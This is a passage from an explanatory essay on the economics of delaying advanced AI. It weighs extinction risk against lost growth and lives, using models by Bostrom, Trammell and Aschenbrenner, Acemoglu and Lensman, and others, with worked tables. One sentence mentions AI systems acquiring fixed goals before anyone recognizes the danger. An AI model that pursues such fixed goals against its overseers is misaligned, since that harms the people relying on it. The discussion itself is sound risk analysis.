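Some delays could even raise the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or into military programmes exempt from the restrictions. If a pause comes too early and seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. The rule still applies in such cases. The cut in risk is negative, so even a short delay isn't worthwhile.

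### The deaths that earlier AI might prevent

So far, the example has counted only the consumption lost by waiting. Waiting can also delay cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who wants to slow down, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 7 million in six weeks, which is 0.09% of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. If safe AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a six-week delay has to cut extinction risk by a further 0.09 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost by waiting. This raises the threshold from 0.11 to about 0.20 percentage points at η = 1, and from 0.04 to about 0.12 at η = 2. If AI would have prevented only half of the deaths, the increase is half as large.

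The years needed to develop and test cures make little difference. If AI arrives six weeks later, each cure also arrives about six weeks later, and the deaths caused by the delay occur further in the future.

Bostrom models this loss, counting only people alive today and leaving out consumption. In the model, these people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because their death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there. If the only options are to launch at once or never, launching increases their average remaining lifespan if the risk of extinction is below 97%. Discounting future years at 3% lowers that limit to about 44%, which is still far above the growth-only p* at η = 2.

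Launch can also be delayed, and Bostrom calculates how long it is best to wait. The table compares those results, with 3% discounting, with the growth-only example. The last column is a correction explained below.

| Risk today | Remaining risk removed per year | Growth only, η = 1 | Growth only, η = 2 | Longer lives only | Longer lives, actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | no wait | 8.8 years | no wait | 6 months |
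| 5% | 50% | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | 7.5 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 9.6 years | 25 years | 2.6 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |

People who mainly hope AI will lengthen lives should want it sooner than people who mainly hope it will raise consumption, which is consistent with Jones's results on medicine.

Bostrom's results overstate the case for hurrying, though. To get an average of 40 more years, the model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. That would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the actual number. Most people alive today are fairly young and most of their deaths are decades away, so far fewer of them would die during a wait of a few years than the model implies. The last column uses the same formula with the actual death rate of about 0.75%. Its 14-year wait is somewhat too long,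 since the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but the corrected wait is still several times the original 2.6 years.

The correction doesn't help people who are old or ill now. Bostrom notes that they have good reason to want AI sooner than the young and healthy do, and that the poor also have good reason to want it sooner. An average wait of a few years hides this conflict, because a wait that long would remove any chance of AI saving someone with two years to live.

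### Early or late

A delay of the same length can reduce risk more at some times than at others. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for the next five years. The best pause at that point is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5% and 1.3 years if it starts at 20%.

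If developers could also choose how quickly to reach that point, they should often get there fast and then wait, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". These scenarios use the same exaggerated death rate and also assume that life after superintelligence is twice as good, which shortens the waits. The rates of safety progress are assumptions too. If most of the useful safety work has to happen before such a system exists, for instance because the system is dangerous to test, the advice to hurry is wrong.

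Lifland wants the opposite order, with a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. A delay that leads to such an agreement could be worth far more than the safety work done during it. Neither Bostrom's model nor the worked example includes this benefit.

A company that acts alone can't wait long at either stage. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Bostrom regards a leading developer using up its lead on safety as one of the less risky kinds of pause, partly because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A few months is enough for the shorter pauses in his scenarios, but most of the waits in the table are longer and would need rules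 that bind every leading developer.

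## When the pace of growth changes the risk

In the calculations so far, AI brings a risk of extinction, and delaying it makes people safer only if someone uses the time to reduce that risk. In two other models, the pace of change itself matters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) find in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that a technology's promise of faster growth is sometimes a reason for society to adopt it more slowly.

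The two papers differ mainly in their assumptions about what happens while society waits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the present world is already dangerous, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology is safe and that people learn about the new one over time.

### Time spent in danger

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already exist, so staying at today's level of technology isn't safe. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe is 63% over a thousand years, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk, because it depends on the state of technology.

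Suppose the yearly risk, h, depends only on the level of technology, A. The total risk society runs at each level is then h times the years it spends there. If progress is twice as fast, society spends half as long at each level and runs half the risk. Faster progress brings dangerous technologies sooner, but society would have reached them anyway.

This helps only if h eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later at any speed.

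### Why a richer society buys more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect h to fall because growth makes people willing to pay for safety. In their model, society spends a share x of its output on safety, which includes income it gives up by banning risky products, and consumes the rest. The yearly risk is

h = k × A^α × (1−x)^β

The constant k sets the overall level of risk. Since α is positive, better technology is more dangerous if x stays the same. Since β is larger than α, society can reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. For example, if α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology doubles the risk, but halving the share of output that people consume divides it by four, so h falls by half overall.

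Cutting consumption c by 1% costs people welfare in proportion to c^(1−η). It also lowers h by β%, which is worth β × h × V, where V is the value of humanity's future. A society that chooses x well keeps adding to its safety spending until the cost equals the benefit, so

h = c^(1−η) / (βV)

At η = 2, each doubling of consumption halves the top of this fraction, while V levels off near a ceiling. The yearly risk h therefore halves too, fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. At η = 1, V keeps growing, but h eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years elapsed, so the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. Below η = 1, h never approaches zero. Long-run survival is possible only if η is above 1, the same condition under which AI-driven growth justified so little risk in Jones's models.

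While society is poor, even the first sacrifice for safety is not worth making, so x is zero and the risk rises with technology. Later the risk falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar rise and fall for inequality. Aschenbrenner (2019) had already found it in a first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, using a model where society also chooses which technologies to research.

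In the published illustration, η is 1.5, ρ and growth are both 2%, and the risk today is 0.1% a year. Society spends nothing on safety for about another 25 years, while the risk climbs to just under 0.2% a year, and then starts spending. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that the long period without safety spending is unappealing, and show that a small change to the formula removes it without affecting the long run.

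### Whose survival improves

Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a sudden jump to the technology of ten years from now would raise the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because society would avoid ten years of risk at roughly today's level.

But the jump also brings the most dangerous decades closer. In a separate calculation with the same inputs, it raises the risk over the next forty years by about 0.4 percentage points. For about a century, the total risk stays higher than it would have been without the jump, and only later generations are safer. People who cared only about themselves would want to avoid the jump unless the extra consumption made up for the added risk. Jones's v of 180 counts only the living, so an analyst can't use it to value the long-run gain.

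In an online discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter also questioned the model's slow pace, asking why the graphs covered hundreds of years when most debates about AI risk concern the next 20 to 100. In the illustration, h eventually falls by only 0.4% a year. Faster growth would make h fall faster, but only if safety policy kept pace.

### When faster growth raises the risk

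The result applies to technology as a whole. Speeding up a single dangerous technology can have the opposite effect if protection against it doesn't speed up too. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the danger grows as (1+t)^m while protection divides it by (1+t)². The chance of long-run survival is about 14% if m is one half, and zero if m is 1 or more. AI resembles this example if its capabilities advance faster than safety research and law.

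Some commentators have nevertheless used the result to argue against slowing AI. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, concludes that a slowdown may be the biggest risk, and 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, advises companies to outrun risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly reject using their paper as a case against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

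Danger can also come from the speed of change, which is called transition risk. If each new technology carries a fixed risk however quickly it arrives, as in Jones's 2024 models, speed doesn't affect the total risk, and only stopping short of the technology reduces it. If the yearly risk rises more than in proportion to speed, developing the same technologies faster increases the total risk.

In an example that combines the two kinds of risk, state risk is 0.1% a year until technology has advanced tenfold, after which the world is safe. Growth of 2% a year adds another 0.01% to the annual risk, and this added risk rises with the square of the growth rate.

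| Growth of technology | Years until safety | Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 0.10% | 21% |
| 2% | 115 | 0.11% | 12% |
| 6.3% | 37 | 0.20% | 7% |
| 10% | 23 | 0.35% | 8% |
| 30% | 8 | 2.35% | 17% |

The total is lowest at 6.3% growth, where speed and the state of technology contribute equally. In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, slowing down reduces both consumption and safety. But the safest rate can be positive and still far below the 30% that Growiec and Prettner consider.

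Good policy makes faster growth less dangerous. When β and η are both 2 and society already spends on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk unless the yearly risk rises faster than the cube of the speed. This result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new pathogens. If every laboratory needs its own safety equipment, faster research doesn't bring the same benefit.

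Safety may also be unable to keep up with growth. If β is no larger than α, society can't prevent a catastrophe without letting consumption fall to zero, and changing the pace of growth affects only when the catastrophe happens. Growth and safety can also compete for scientists, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes in discussing an earlier model by Jones.

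The most serious objection is political. In the 2019 discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman argued that fear of losing to a rival can lead countries to build dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". Growiec and Prettner agree that poor coordination could stop the risk from falling, and add that AI systems might acquire fixed goals before anyone recognizes the danger.

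*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts money from safety to speed. In markets above a critical size, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can raise or lower the danger depending on the size of the market.

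The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to an earlier version of the model. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about his paper, the earlier model ties risk to consumption, whereas technology plausibly drives the worst risks. The 2024 version makes risk depend directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the criticism.

### Waiting to learn

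In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, an economy runs safely on an old technology, and each sector can switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, the damage increases with how capable the technology is, and some of the sectors using it can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots after finding that they harm learning.

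The numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it takes twenty years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the 20% falls to about 8% after twenty years and 3% after forty. People in the model care only about expected output (η is 0), so they are cautious only because some harm is irreversible.

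A two-period example shows why the promise of faster growth can be a reason to wait. The old technology produces 1 unit in each period. The new one produces 1.5 units in the first period and Q in the second, so a larger Q means faster growth. The new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and everyone finds out between the periods whether it is. If it is harmful, half of those who have adopted it can switch back. The rest suffer damage of 3Q, which leaves them with −2Q in the second period.

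| Second-period output (Q) | Never adopt | Adopt now | Wait, then adopt if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 9.2 |

Adopting now adds half a unit in the first period. It also creates a 10% chance of getting −2Q in the second period instead of the 1 unit from the old technology, so the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 + 2Q). That is 0.4 units if Q is 1.5, 0.7 if Q is 3 and 2.1 if Q is 10. Faster growth increases this loss but not the half unit people give up by waiting, because they still get Q in the second period if the technology is safe.

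When Q is 3, people would give up as much as 0.7 of the 1.5 units they could produce in the first period in order to wait. They would do so only for the news they could get by waiting. If they waited, learned nothing and then adopted the technology anyway, they would expect 2.9 units in total, less than the 3.4 from adopting at once.

Adoption is gradual when sectors differ in how much harm they could suffer. If Q is 3, a sector should adopt at once if the possible damage is less than about 2.3 times its output. If Q is 10, the limit falls to 1.4 times, so fewer sectors should adopt at once.

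Acemoglu and Lensman find the same pattern over many years. They assume that the old technology grows at 2% a year and that a disaster would do damage worth between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Companies adopt too soon if they bear only part of the damage, and the government can help by keeping the technology out of the most vulnerable sectors until it looks safer.

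### How far the result extends to AI

Faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner, though still gradually.

The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, because otherwise the value of the future is infinite. It therefore can't represent the 10% or 30% growth assumed in other models of AI.

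Extinction doesn't fit the assumption that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities. In the previous section's worked example with η = 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% increases the loss from extinction only slightly, from 180 to 192 years of consumption. The case for slower adoption when growth is faster is therefore stronger for harms such as disinformation and cyberattacks, which may get worse as AI improves.

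A further difficulty is that years without advanced AI provide little evidence about how dangerous it is, and nobody learns from a disaster that kills everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume that evidence arrives at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies that are adopting AI and have to pay to learn about it. A company can learn about its own use of AI from a small trial and leave the larger decision open, but it learns nothing about its own operations by simply waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest limited experiments as a subject for future work.

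More recent research is about which rules work best while people are still learning. Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Liability can't help with extinction, since no court would be left to award damages. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), cited in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), show that a speed limit that adapts to new evidence offers the best protection in the worst case.

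### What waiting is worth

Learning more about extinction risk can be valuable even if waiting makes AI no safer. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, and use the worked example at η = 2, where p* is 6.4%. The average risk is 5.05%, which is below p*, so a society that could learn nothing more should adopt AI. If it could learn the true risk, it would adopt AI only if that risk was 0.1%. Learning the true risk immediately would be worth about 3.5 years of today's consumption per person, and society should be willing to wait up to 17 years to learn it.

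At η = 1, p* is 33%, so society would adopt AI whichever figure was right. Learning which one was right would have no value, because it could not change the decision.

State risk, by contrast, weakens the case for delay. If other technologies carry a risk of 0.1% a year that AI would eliminate, a one-year delay lowers the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. To be worthwhile, the delay then has to cut the risk from AI by about 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.98 at η = 1, and by about 0.4 instead of 0.31 at η = 2. A delay that did not reduce the risk from AI would have a negative safety value, and people would pay to avoid it even if it did not reduce their consumption. If AI would leave the other risks in place, delaying it would not lower survival in this way.

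Competitors may be unable to wait for information, however valuable it is. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that the standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts delay, yet the United States and China are speeding up. In Tan's model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a worse catastrophe raises the value AI must have to be worth deploying but doesn't change the point at which rivals rush to deploy first. Rivals therefore deploy AI at an expected loss in a wider range of cases.

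Gan's own model applies the distinction between state and transition risk to a single AI company. Running an AI model carries a risk every month, while training a stronger one carries a risk that depends on the size of the improvement. Slowing down without extra safety research raises the total risk, because the company runs dangerous models for longer and still trains the same stronger ones.

The outcome is very different if the company uses the time for safety. In a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, 18 months of development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan considers a policy in which the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development path. The company's computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power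 instead of half and use the rest for safety.

Gan requires the policy to cap the monthly risk and delay development by no more than a year. If safety research is just productive enough for the policy to meet both limits, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The risk falls by far more than is needed to justify a year's delay. Even if AI carried a risk of only 2%, reducing it by the same proportion would justify the delay at either value of η. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no division of computing power can meet both limits.
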